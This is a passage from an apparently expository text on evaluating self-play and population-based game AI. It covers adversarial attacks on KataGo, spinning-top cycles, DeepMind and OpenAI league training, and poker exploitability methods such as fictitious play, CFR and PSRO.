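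One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

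This makes it unlikely that the adversary had just memorised a sequence of moves that happened to confuse one network. The trained adversary itself transferred less well, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF, but it was still planning for KataGo's replies. Even these rates are high for a policy that loses to amateurs.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 test games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the updated networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

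Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this contest with newer networks and new defences.

| KataGo version | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
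| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't need a ring, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives an input that marks such moves as illegal.

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained that adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated the process. Given at least 16 visits, each new KataGo beat nearly all earlier adversaries, and each adversary could beat earlier versions of KataGo. Both sides were making what Miconi calls historical progress. The researchers then trained a fresh adversary that had never seen the intermediate versions. With less than 5% of the computing power used for the final KataGo, it won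 81% of games at 512 visits.

Defending against these new rings is no harder for a human than defending against the old ones. KataGo, however, seems to have learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. (The defence wasn't useless. At high visit counts, the final version was harder to attack than the original.)

The network's architecture was another possible cause. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, but ring attacks beat it too. The team considers self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. This is plausible but not proven, since the experiment ruled out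 only one alternative.

None of the three defences withstood newly trained adversaries. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so these tests don't show how well KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks would hold up. Good results against the published attacks wouldn't show this either, because the May 2023 version also did well against those attacks. To find out, researchers would need to train new adversaries against the newest networks.

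KataGo's rating accurately measured its strength against ordinary opponents, which had risen far above any human's. Its results against the most damaging opponent researchers could find did not improve in the same way. Training had rarely tested its defense against such an opponent, because copies of KataGo had not learned to attack rings, and rating matches against similar programs didn't test it either.

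### How cyclic real games are

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose picturing a game's policies as points in a spinning top. A policy's height represents its overall skill, and the width at each height represents how many policies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few policies lose to everyone, and widest in the middle, where there are many styles of play. It narrows again towards perfect play, where skill matters more than style.

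"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains enormous cycles of policies, in which each policy beats the next and the last beats the first. Players can exchange at least 1,000 bits of information through the stones they place on half of the board, before either player is certain to win or lose. One can therefore define $2^{1000}$ policies, each of which begins by encoding its own number in where it places its stones. Once both players know the other's number, they look up the winner in a prearranged table, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle through all $2^{1000}$ policies.

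Nobody would play like this to win, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect these policies to be weak. The proof shows that cycles exist in Go, but it doesn't show that they matter between good players. To investigate that question, the researchers examined samples of policies from nine real games and found the spinning-top shape in each.

They measured width with *Nash clustering*. This method finds an equilibrium mixture of all the policies, sets aside the policies in that mixture as the first cluster, and repeats this with the rest. Every cluster contains a single policy in a purely transitive game, while all three moves in rock-paper-scissors form one cluster.

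The policies in these samples came from computer programs, which may not play like people. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, therefore looked for the same shape in human games. They collected more than a billion records from two online chess servers, Lichess and FICS, but used only 120,000 Lichess games per month, or around 12 million from 2013 to 2021. They built a table of payoffs between strategies from the results and the players' ratings, then measured Nash clusters and counted cycles of three.

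Both measures were largest at middling ratings and smaller at either end, as the spinning top predicts. In the Lichess data for 2020, the peak coincided with the range of most players' ratings, about 1300 to 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues conclude that cycles tend to hold players back at this level. A simpler explanation for part of the overlap is that online servers typically give every newcomer the same starting rating, so many players would have ratings near it even if chess had no cycles. The analysis used results and ratings rather than moves, so it can't identify which styles beat which.

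If cycles matter less as skill rises, comparisons between very strong Go programs should be mostly transitive. AlphaGo Zero's match with AlphaGo Master fits this, since the rating gap predicted the result well. But Wang and colleagues point out that their adversary is a clear exception, because it beats a superhuman program and loses to amateurs.

The conflict is sharpest in a simplified model that Czarnecki and colleagues use for their proofs. It sorts policies into layers, and every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, so all members of a cycle must be in the same layer. KataGo, the adversary and the amateurs form a cycle, so the model must put KataGo in the same layer as amateurs. The spinning top may still be a good description of policies meant to play well in general, but a sample of such policies is unlikely to include one that an attacker has trained to exploit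 a single opponent.

The layered model also gives a reason to train with a population. Suppose each new policy must beat every current member before it can replace one. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this process converges if the population is at least as large as the lowest layer that any member occupies. Once the population contains every policy in that layer, a newcomer can beat them all only if it comes from a higher layer. A small population can cycle instead, as a single self-playing policy did in the disc game.

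## Capture the Flag, Dota 2 and StarCraft II: scores within a population

Training a population of policies can guard against cycles, as Czarnecki and colleagues suggested with their layered model. It also makes scores harder to interpret, because each policy's score depends on many other policies that are learning at the same time. Between 2017 and 2019, DeepMind trained populations to play the video games Capture the Flag and StarCraft II. OpenAI trained a single policy to play Dota 2, partly against its own past versions.

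### How population-based training works

Training a neural network involves *hyperparameters*, settings that training doesn't itself learn. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each update changes the network. The best values may differ between early and late training, and trying out whole schedules one after another takes too long. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced an algorithm that adjusts hyperparameters within a single run. Each member of a population repeats four steps:

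1. It trains for a while with its own hyperparameters.
2. The program scores it.
3. If it is doing badly, it copies the network and hyperparameters of a better member.
4. After copying, it changes the hyperparameters at random and goes on training.

Their toy example has two members, each consisting of two numbers. The aim is to maximise

$$Q = 1.2 - \theta_0^2 - \theta_1^2,$$

but training can only follow the slope of a substitute, $1.2 - h_0\theta_0^2 - h_1\theta_1^2$, where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are hyperparameters. Both members start at (0.9, 0.9). One has $h = (1, 0)$, so it moves its first number to zero and never changes its second. It gets stuck at $Q = 1.2 - 0.81 = 0.39$, as does the other member, which has $h = (0, 1)$. A random change that makes both hyperparameters positive lets a member move both numbers to zero and reach the maximum of 1.2.

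The score $Q$ is fixed, so a member that reaches 1.0 is better than any member that ever scored 0.39, whatever the rest of the population is doing. The population's best score is therefore an absolute measure. The same is true of the main experiments, which scored translation programs by how closely their output matched reference translations, and game-playing programs by the points they earned. (Repeated selection on the same test sentences could still favour members that happen to suit those sentences.)

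The algorithm can also use a member's win rate against the other members as its score. The copying step still works, because it only requires knowing which of two members is currently better. But the best score in the population no longer measures progress.

### A 60% win rate before and after everyone improves

Suppose a population has ten members. The best has an Elo rating of 1070 and the other nine have 1000, on a scale anchored to an outside opponent. With its 70-point lead, the best member wins 60% of its games. Each of the others wins 40% of its games against the best and 50% against the other eight, or 48.9% overall. The average over all ten is 50%, as the zero-average identity requires.

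Now let every member gain 300 points. No difference between two members changes, so neither does any win rate.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best member against the rest | 60% | 60% |
| Average over the population | 50% | 50% |
| Best member against a frozen copy of the old best | 50% | 85% |
| Frozen copy of the old best against the current population | 59% | 20% |

(Before the change, the frozen copy wins 59% rather than 60% because one of its ten opponents is its equal.) 

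Copying can even lower the top score without making any member worse. If the nine weaker members all copy the best one, they improve, but every member then wins half its games, so the best member's win rate falls from 60% to 50%.

### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players return to their own base when an opponent tags them. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained 30 policies together on a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Teams had two players, the maps were random, and each policy saw only the screen and the game's points.

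A single win or loss after 4,500 actions gives a policy little to learn from, so each policy also received rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag. Population-based training adjusted these rewards separately for each policy. Total reward is therefore not comparable between policies, or even for one policy over time, because a policy can receive more simply by inheriting larger rewards for the same events.

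Selection depended on the estimated probability of winning. The researchers assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. If policies $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, two copies of $i$ beat two copies of $j$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-2(r_i - r_j)/400}},$$

so a lead of 74 points gives a 70% chance. The program regularly compared each policy with another, and the loser of a sufficiently uneven comparison copied the winner's network, rewards and hyperparameters. (The preprint puts the cutoff at a win probability of "less than 70%", which may be a slip, since evenly matched policies would meet it.)

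Training also favoured close games. When the program filled a game, it was about five times as likely to pick a policy equal in strength to the first player as one that the first player would beat 80% of the time. This pulled raw win rates towards 50%, even for a policy well ahead of the others.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) measured progress in Capture the Flag by running separate tournaments with saved versions of the policies, scripted bots and people, with one bot's rating fixed at 1000. During training, the policies' rating rose from near 500, the level of random play, to nearly 1,600 after 450,000 games. It passed that of average human players at around 100,000 games and strong ones at around 180,000.

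A comparison run used plain self-play and rewarded only winning, and its rating stayed near 500. The average win rate during training was 50% both in this run, which learned almost nothing, and in the most successful run, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

In the human tournament, which had 40 participants, pairs of people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of trained policies. The policies had faster reactions and better aim, but strong human players still won only 21% of the time in a later test where the policies saw the game 267 milliseconds late.

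Games against two professional testers showed that the policies were much easier to exploit when opponents could study them on a fixed map, a weakness the tournament had not revealed. The testers played repeatedly against the same pair of policies on one complicated map that was not used in training. After six hours they could win consistently by working out which routes the policies preferred and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games.

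The researchers also tested the policies on a version of the game without opponents, where two teammates only fetch flags. The full method's policies scored 37 flags per match, compared with 9 for self-play with the game's standard points as rewards and 44 for policies trained specifically for fetching. Weak opponents can't explain these scores, so the population had learned to navigate and collect flags, as well as to beat its own members.

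### Dota 2 and its reference opponents

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base. OpenAI began with a one-against-one version, and its *More on Dota 2* (2017) plots its best bot's rating in TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo. The ratings came from games between OpenAI's own bots and rose in a nearly straight line, which OpenAI interpreted as exponential improvement. Equal rating steps do multiply the odds of winning by equal factors if the results are transitive. But the chained rating in the disc game also rose in a straight line.

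Games against people are better evidence that the improvement was real. In early June 2017 the bot beat a tester rated higher than about 15% of players. On 8 July it narrowly won its first game against a semi-professional rated higher than 99.99% of players, and in August it beat several top professionals. On 10 August it beat Sumail, a leading one-against-one player, 6–0. The 11 August version won 60% of its games against the 10 August version, a lead of about 70 Elo points.

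In the same week, self-play produced behaviour aimed at other bots. One new version started to lose a lot of health at the beginning of each game, and OpenAI found that it was baiting its opponents into attacking too aggressively. Further self-play taught the bot to counter the trick, but in the meantime OpenAI used an older version for the opening.

People also found ways to win that self-play had not covered. The professional player Pajkatt won a game with an item that the bot had never faced so early, and OpenAI then added it to training. At a public event, players played more than 1,000 games against the bot, trying to beat it by any means. One successful trick was to lure computer-controlled soldiers into chasing a player around the map until the bot's tower fell.

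OpenAI Five, the program for the full game, trained from June 2018 to April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. They subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's reward, so the average reward in games between identical copies was necessarily zero.

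They therefore measured progress against a pool of fixed reference opponents. A random policy had a TrueSkill rating of 0, and a lead of 8.3 points meant a win rate of about 80%. A rating of 200 is about 24 leads of that size above random play. Direct matches can't measure a gap that large because the stronger side would win every game, so the scale depends on reference opponents with ratings in between.

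Researchers can compare separate training runs by using fixed reference opponents, but not by using win rates within each run. In one experiment, processing eight times as much data per update let a policy reach a rating of 175 in about 40% as many updates.

But even with fixed opponents, the test put early versions of the program at a disadvantage. The game and the program's controls changed during the project, and Berner and colleagues tested every saved version in the final environment, which differed slightly from the one the early versions had trained in. They think this contributed to a bend in the rating curve.

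In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 public games and won 99.4%. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those games, its record was 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. The 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams won more than once. All these games were limited to 17 of the 117 playable heroes.

Berner and colleagues trained a second policy, Rerun, from scratch in the final environment with about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when they stopped training it, so beating the world champions did not mean that OpenAI Five was close to perfect play.

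### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players choose one of three races, each with different units, then gather resources, build armies and fight, usually without seeing what the opponent is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a network to imitate human games, then trained copies of it in a *league* of current policies and frozen past versions.

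The league had three kinds of learner:

- *Main agents*, one per race, played against themselves and all the frozen versions. They were the policies that DeepMind wanted to keep.
- *Main exploiters*, also one per race, played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
- *League exploiters*, two per race, played against all the frozen versions and looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

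Zhang and colleagues explain that main agents never restarted, whereas exploiters could return to the imitation network after adding a frozen copy to the league. A main exploiter could therefore specialise in one attack without being a good all-round player. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen versions.

Main agents chose many of their opponents by *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which favours the opponents that beat them most often. Suppose three past versions beat the current policy in 10%, 20% and 50% of games. If it plays all three equally often, it wins 73% of its games. If it chooses them in proportion to how often they beat it, it plays the hardest opponent in 62.5% of its games, and its overall win rate falls to 62.5% even though the policy hasn't changed.

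Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting with one map and one race. They rated each method's policies against separate test opponents. They also recorded each policy's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Choice of opponents | Rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
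| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The two measures rank the methods differently. Plain self-play, in the third row, is second by rating but last by worst win rate. Its rating was only 21 points below the best method's, which would correspond to losing 53% of games between the two, yet on average it lost more often than it won against at least one of its own past versions.

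The worst win rate is a strict test of what Miconi calls historical progress, but it isn't a good measure of strength either. Each method faces its own past versions, so a method that produces weak policies also gets weak opponents. A policy that never changed would score 50%, better than self-play's 46%. Judging how strong the policies became requires the rating.

DeepMind also tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service. The imitation network ranked above 84% of players, and the final main agents ranked above 99.8%. Battle.net picks opponents of similar rating, so a win rate would be a poor measure of skill, but the ratings are informative because the human players weren't adapting to AlphaStar. For the same reason, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, these games didn't measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

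The league's main agents improved against held-out opponents trained to follow particular human strategies, while the main exploiters' ratings fell over time. Vinyals and colleagues take both as signs that the main agents became harder to exploit. The exploiters' ratings are weaker evidence because they came from games against the whole league, so they could also have fallen if later exploiters specialised more narrowly in attacking the current main agents.

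### Comparing whole populations

If policies beat each other in cycles, it can make more sense to rate a population than any one member. Balduzzi and colleagues propose *relative population performance* for this. Let $A$ be the table of payoffs when every policy in population $P$ plays every policy in population $Q$. Each side then chooses a mixture of its own policies, with shares $p$ and $q$. The measure is the payoff when both choose as well as possible:

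$$v(P,Q) = \max_p \min_q \; p^{\mathsf T} A\, q.$$

As *NeuPL* (2022) explains, some mixture of policies in $P$ earns at least this much against every mixture in $Q$.

Suppose $P$ contains rock and paper, and $Q$ contains paper and scissors. $P$ does best by playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, which loses an average of a third of a point per game against either paper or scissors. If $P$ gains scissors, it can play rock a third of the time and scissors two thirds, which wins an average of a third of a point against either. Its relative performance rises from −1/3 to 1/3, although none of the original policies has changed.

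The measure is absolute only if $Q$ stays fixed. Any population scores zero against itself, so plotting a population's score against its current self would give another flat line.

Adding a policy to $P$ can't lower $P$'s score against a fixed $Q$, because the new policy can be given zero weight. But it can make the population's best mixture easier to exploit, as *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) points out. Suppose a population has a single policy, which plays rock and paper equally often. Its exploitability is 0.5, because paper beats it by 0.5 on average. If the population gains a policy that always plays paper, that policy beats the original, so the best mixture within the population is paper alone. Scissors always beats paper, so exploitability rises to 1.

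Vinyals and colleagues used relative population performance to test whether exploiters improved the league.

| League | Main agents' rating | League's relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The two measures agree here. The rating is the clearer evidence that exploiters helped the main agents, because having more kinds of policy to choose from is enough to give a league an advantage in the last column.

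*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applies similar ideas to Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The researchers found cycles among saved versions of a self-play program, so they built JiangJun to train against a population. At each stage, it calculates an equilibrium mixture of its existing policies, trains a new policy against that mixture, and adds the new policy to the population. Their evidence that this method handles the cycles includes relative population performance.

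JiangJun also won more than 85% of its games against a version of AlphaZero for Xiangqi. Opponents trained to exploit each program won 8.41% of games against JiangJun and 25.53% against the AlphaZero version, so JiangJun did better on both strength and measured exploitability. These win rates are only lower bounds on how exploitable the programs are. JiangJun's 99.41% win rate against people online is less informative about exploitability, as KataGo's record against professionals showed.

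### Later work on these methods

Reproducing AlphaStar's league took a lot of computing time. When *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt it with less computing power, a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days. Choosing harder past opponents more often still let the policy consistently beat its earlier versions. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) proposes a way to train exploiters with less data.

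Researchers have continued to use past opponents in simpler ways, as in Ding's 2026 badminton player and the archive methods in the 2025 comparison of predator and prey robots. Neither project tested a league with exploiters, so they don't show whether exploiters are worth training.

The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go came closer to such a test. Each adversary had much the same role as a main exploiter, but training against them did not protect KataGo from a new adversary. A league's main agents may therefore do worse against a new exploiter than against the exploiters they trained with.

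## Poker: when the average improves and no single policy does

If an exploiter fails to beat a policy, a better exploiter might still succeed. In small poker games, researchers can check this by calculating the best possible opponent exactly. *NashPG* counts 12 distinct decision situations in Kuhn poker, a toy version of the game, and 936 in Leduc poker, a larger one. Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) report in *BluffJAX* that a player who acts at random loses 0.458 per hand to the best opponent in Kuhn poker and 2.374 in Leduc poker.

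Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a good player has to be unpredictable. Opponents will fold to a player who bets only with strong hands and call a player who bluffs all the time. The strategy that best exploits one habit can itself be exploited, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Fictitious play

*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, looks for an unexploitable policy. In each round, it adds the policy that best responds to the average of all earlier ones. Rudolph and colleagues explain that a player can use this average as a policy by picking one of the earlier rounds at random before each game and playing that round's policy until the game ends.

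Suppose fictitious play starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors. If two moves are equally good replies, it chooses the one it didn't play in the previous round.

| Round | Move | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the move | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.17 |
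| 9 | rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 12 | paper | 4, 5, 3 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 99 | rock | 34, 32, 33 | 1 | 0.01 |

The move in round 99 is the same as the move in round 1, and its counter still beats it every time. But the population's average is now close to playing each move a third of the time, and no opponent can exploit an equal mix. The population has therefore improved, although no single policy has. It has contained all three moves since round 4, so all its improvement since then came from changes in their shares.

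The disc game has the same property. Each of the twelve versions on the rim has exploitability 1, but a player who picks one of them at random before every game has exploitability 0, because their positions average to the centre. Self-play produced all the versions needed for this unbeatable policy but kept only the latest one.

In fictitious play, each new move's winning margin against the earlier average shrinks, from 1 in round 2 to about 0.01 in round 99. The new move is the best possible reply, so its margin equals the average's exploitability. The falling curve therefore shows the average improving, though it could be mistaken for a learner that has stopped making progress. If training had found a poor reply instead, the margin would also be small, but it would be much weaker evidence that the average is hard to exploit.

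Convergence can be slow. If ties go to the move just played, the average's exploitability after 100 rounds is 0.08 instead of 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues ran exact fictitious play for 512 rounds in three much larger games, and its exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29. A version of *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR) reached about 0.001 or less in the same number of rounds. CFR tracks how much more each action would have won in every decision situation, and shifts towards the actions that would have won more. It also relies on averaging, because the theory guarantees that the average over all rounds approaches an unexploitable policy, but not that the latest policy does.

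### Competition programs that lose more than folding

In the poker competition that Lisý and Bowling studied, the strongest programs ran CFR on simplified versions of the game, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. CFR had mostly converged in these simplified games, so the programs were close to unexploitable there. It was unclear how much of that protection carried over to real no-limit hold'em, which is far too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly.

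Lisý and Bowling's attacker, *local best response*, doesn't see the program's cards, but it can look up how often the program would take each action with any hand. It starts by treating all possible hands as equally likely. Whenever the program acts, the attacker multiplies each hand's probability by how often the program takes that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the program raises with 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones, a raise changes the odds of a strong hand from even to four to one.

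The attacker then chooses its own action by assuming that nobody will bet again. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the cost of calling and $a$ the size of a raise. If the program folds with probability $f$, and the attacker would otherwise win with probability $w$, the raise is worth

$$U = fP + (1-f)\,\big[\,w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\,\big].$$

Setting $f$ and $a$ to zero gives the value of a call. Folding is worth zero, so the attacker folds if every other option has negative value. The attacker looks only one action ahead, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

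The table gives the attacker's winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind (mBB), with margins of error up to about 150 mBB. The two Hyperborean programs are University of Alberta entries from 2013 and 2014. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mBB per hand, the average of the big blind (1,000) and the small blind (500).

| Program | Attacker only calls or folds | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | Many bet sizes, all four rounds | Many bet sizes, last two rounds |
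|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Every program's largest loss is more than four times what it would lose by folding. Competition matches hadn't revealed this, presumably because most of the leading programs had the same basic design and none searched for weaknesses the way this attacker did.

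The table also shows how much a lower bound depends on the attacker. With many bet sizes in all four rounds, the attacker wins only 574 mBB from Hyperborean 2014, which would make the program look better than folding. If the attacker only checks and calls in the first two rounds, it wins 4,675 mBB. Lisý and Bowling explain that the attacker is greedy, so it bets too much before it has learned enough about the program's hand.

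The bound was useless in one case, when Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished every hand but used very few bet sizes. An attacker limited to the same sizes lost 536 mBB per hand, although the best opponent under that limit would have won 90. When the attacker could use more sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. The first attack's failure therefore wasn't evidence that the program was hard to beat.

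These tests don't include Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition, because its developers couldn't support the evaluation in time. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, but they didn't measure it.

### Adding the best reply to a population

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a way to build a population of policies for games too large for exact methods. PSRO starts with one random policy and adds new ones much as JiangJun did, by training each against a mixture of the existing policies. It chooses the mixture based on the results of matches between all the policies.

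The choice of mixture matters a lot. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the self-play loop from the disc game, and equal weights give fictitious play. PSRO usually chooses an equilibrium of the current population, a mixture that no member can beat. With exact best replies, this is the older *double oracle* method. It must eventually reach an unexploitable mixture, because in the worst case it adds every possible strategy.

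Before then, a new policy can make the mixture more exploitable, as when the rock-and-paper population gained a policy that always played paper. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to prevent this and an example with three strategies, in which B beats A by 1, C beats B by 2, and A draws with C. The population starts with only A, and the best reply is B. Once B is added, the equilibrium of the game restricted to A and B is to always play B. Exploitability doubles from 1, the margin by which B beats A, to 2, the margin by which C beats B.

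Anytime PSRO instead looks for the mixture of current members that does best against any opponent, including strategies that aren't yet in the population.

| Population | PSRO's mixture | Exploitability | Anytime mixture | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| A, B | B | 2 | ⅔ A, ⅓ B | 0.67 |
| A, B, C | C | 0 | C | 0 |

(McAleer and colleagues add up the figures for the two players, so theirs are twice as large.)

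In the second row, B is better by the relative measure, but the anytime mixture is better by the absolute one. Within the population, B can't lose, while the anytime mixture loses to B by 0.67. Against any of the three strategies, the anytime mixture still loses at most 0.67, while B can lose 2.

It is easy to see why the exact anytime method never gets worse. If $P_t$ is the population in round $t$, the exploitability of its chosen mixture is

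$$e_t = \min_{p \text{ over } P_t}\; \max_b\; u(b,p).$$

Adding a policy can't raise this minimum, because the mixture can always give the new policy zero weight. PSRO lacks this guarantee because its mixture is chosen against only the opponents $b$ in the population, and a mixture that is safe against them may do very badly against other opponents.

*Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that PSRO's exploitability can rise arbitrarily before it converges. This matters because researchers usually have to stop PSRO long before it has found every useful strategy. In a simple hill-climbing game that McAleer and colleagues tested, PSRO took about 5 million episodes to get back to the exploitability of its random starting point.

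The anytime version for large games can't calculate the best opponent for every mixture, so it keeps training one opponent while it shifts the mixture towards policies that do well against that opponent. This version loses the guarantee because the opponent may be weak, but its mixture rarely became more exploitable in the experiments. With neural networks in Leduc poker, it did about as well as PSRO overall, with much smaller swings in exploitability. It did better than PSRO in Goofspiel, a larger card game about bidding.

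Large games remain hard even with these methods. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, newly trained exploiters beat PSRO's policy in 97% of games from one side and 88% from the other. They also beat the policies from every other method compared more than half the time.

### Does plain self-play have to cycle?

Fictitious play, CFR and PSRO all return an average or mixture of policies, which is awkward with neural networks. Averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their play, so one has to store many networks or train another to imitate the average. Using only the latest policy would be simpler if it were good enough.

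Many researchers had dismissed that option because plain self-play can cycle in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that its bad reputation came partly from poor settings. They compared seven algorithms on Liar's Dice and on two hidden-move versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex. These games raise the same problem as poker, and a policy's exploitability in them can be calculated exactly.

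Three of the algorithms, PPO, PPG and MMD, were ordinary *policy gradient* methods, which make an action more likely if it did better than expected. All three also limit how much the policy changes at once. The other four included PSRO, NFSP (which is based on fictitious play), and a method based on CFR. In each game, every algorithm ran three times with each of 50 combinations of settings. The best five combinations then got ten fresh runs each, which brought the total to 7,000 runs.

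The three policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall, with roughly equal results. NFSP and R-NaD, a less standard policy gradient method, matched them in a few cases. In the four board games, at least half of PSRO's settings in the first stage ended with exploitability above 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. Head-to-head matches produced a similar ranking, so the relative and absolute measures mostly agreed.

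The *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping a policy random, was important. The best results came with a bonus weight between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software packages used defaults between 0 and 0.01. These low defaults could explain why earlier comparisons found policy gradient methods so weak.

The disc game shows how such a bonus can stop a cycle. Without one, a gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the policy outwards. Now add a pull of strength $\alpha$ towards the centre, so that a policy at distance $r$ moves to distance

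$$r\sqrt{(1-\eta\alpha)^2 + \eta^2}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and no pull, a policy that starts at distance 0.5 is at distance 0.82 after 100 steps, while with a pull of $\alpha = 0.2$ it is at 0.11. The first policy has become much more exploitable and the second much less, but each would have scored exactly zero against a copy of itself at every step.

The example makes the entropy bonus look slightly better than it usually is, because the centre of the disc happens to be unexploitable. In most games, the most random policy is a bad one, so a constant pull towards it leaves some exploitability. *NashDreamer* (2026) makes this point about MMD with a fixed reference policy. R-NaD instead pulls towards a reference policy that it periodically replaces with the current one, and under the right conditions this leads to an unexploitable policy.

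Rudolph and colleagues' results are evidence against the belief that researchers must use an average or a population to get good results in these games. They don't refute the weaker theory that self-play cycles when it is unregularised. Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the stronger belief either. Four of their five games are quite similar, they tested only one version of each rival approach, and early tests suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving with more training.

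The results also depend heavily on tuning. *GARIP* (2026) compares methods at their default settings, where MMD does badly. Its exploitability in Kuhn poker is 0.54, compared with 0.043 for fictitious play and 0.076 for GARIP's own method. The paper doesn't claim that its method would keep this advantage over MMD if every method used its best settings.

Another objection is that the benchmark games are too easy to explore. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out that they rarely require a long search for a distant reward. Its method still builds on regularised policy gradients, so the paper criticises the benchmark without supporting a return to the older methods.

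A small takeover-auction game gives mixed support. In *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026), PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007 and PPO 0.031, while NFSP didn't converge in the time allowed. A simpler policy gradient method stalled at about 0.37, so the details of the method clearly matter. These figures are for an average of policies from late in training, so they don't show that the final policy alone would have done as well.

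Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report further progress with policy gradients. Farina also co-authored Rudolph's paper, so this isn't an independent check. Their method estimates more precisely how good each action was by averaging over later actions instead of relying on the ones the policy happened to choose. On three of the same games, the policies it trained had exact exploitability more than 15% lower than those trained with tuned PPO, PPG and MMD.

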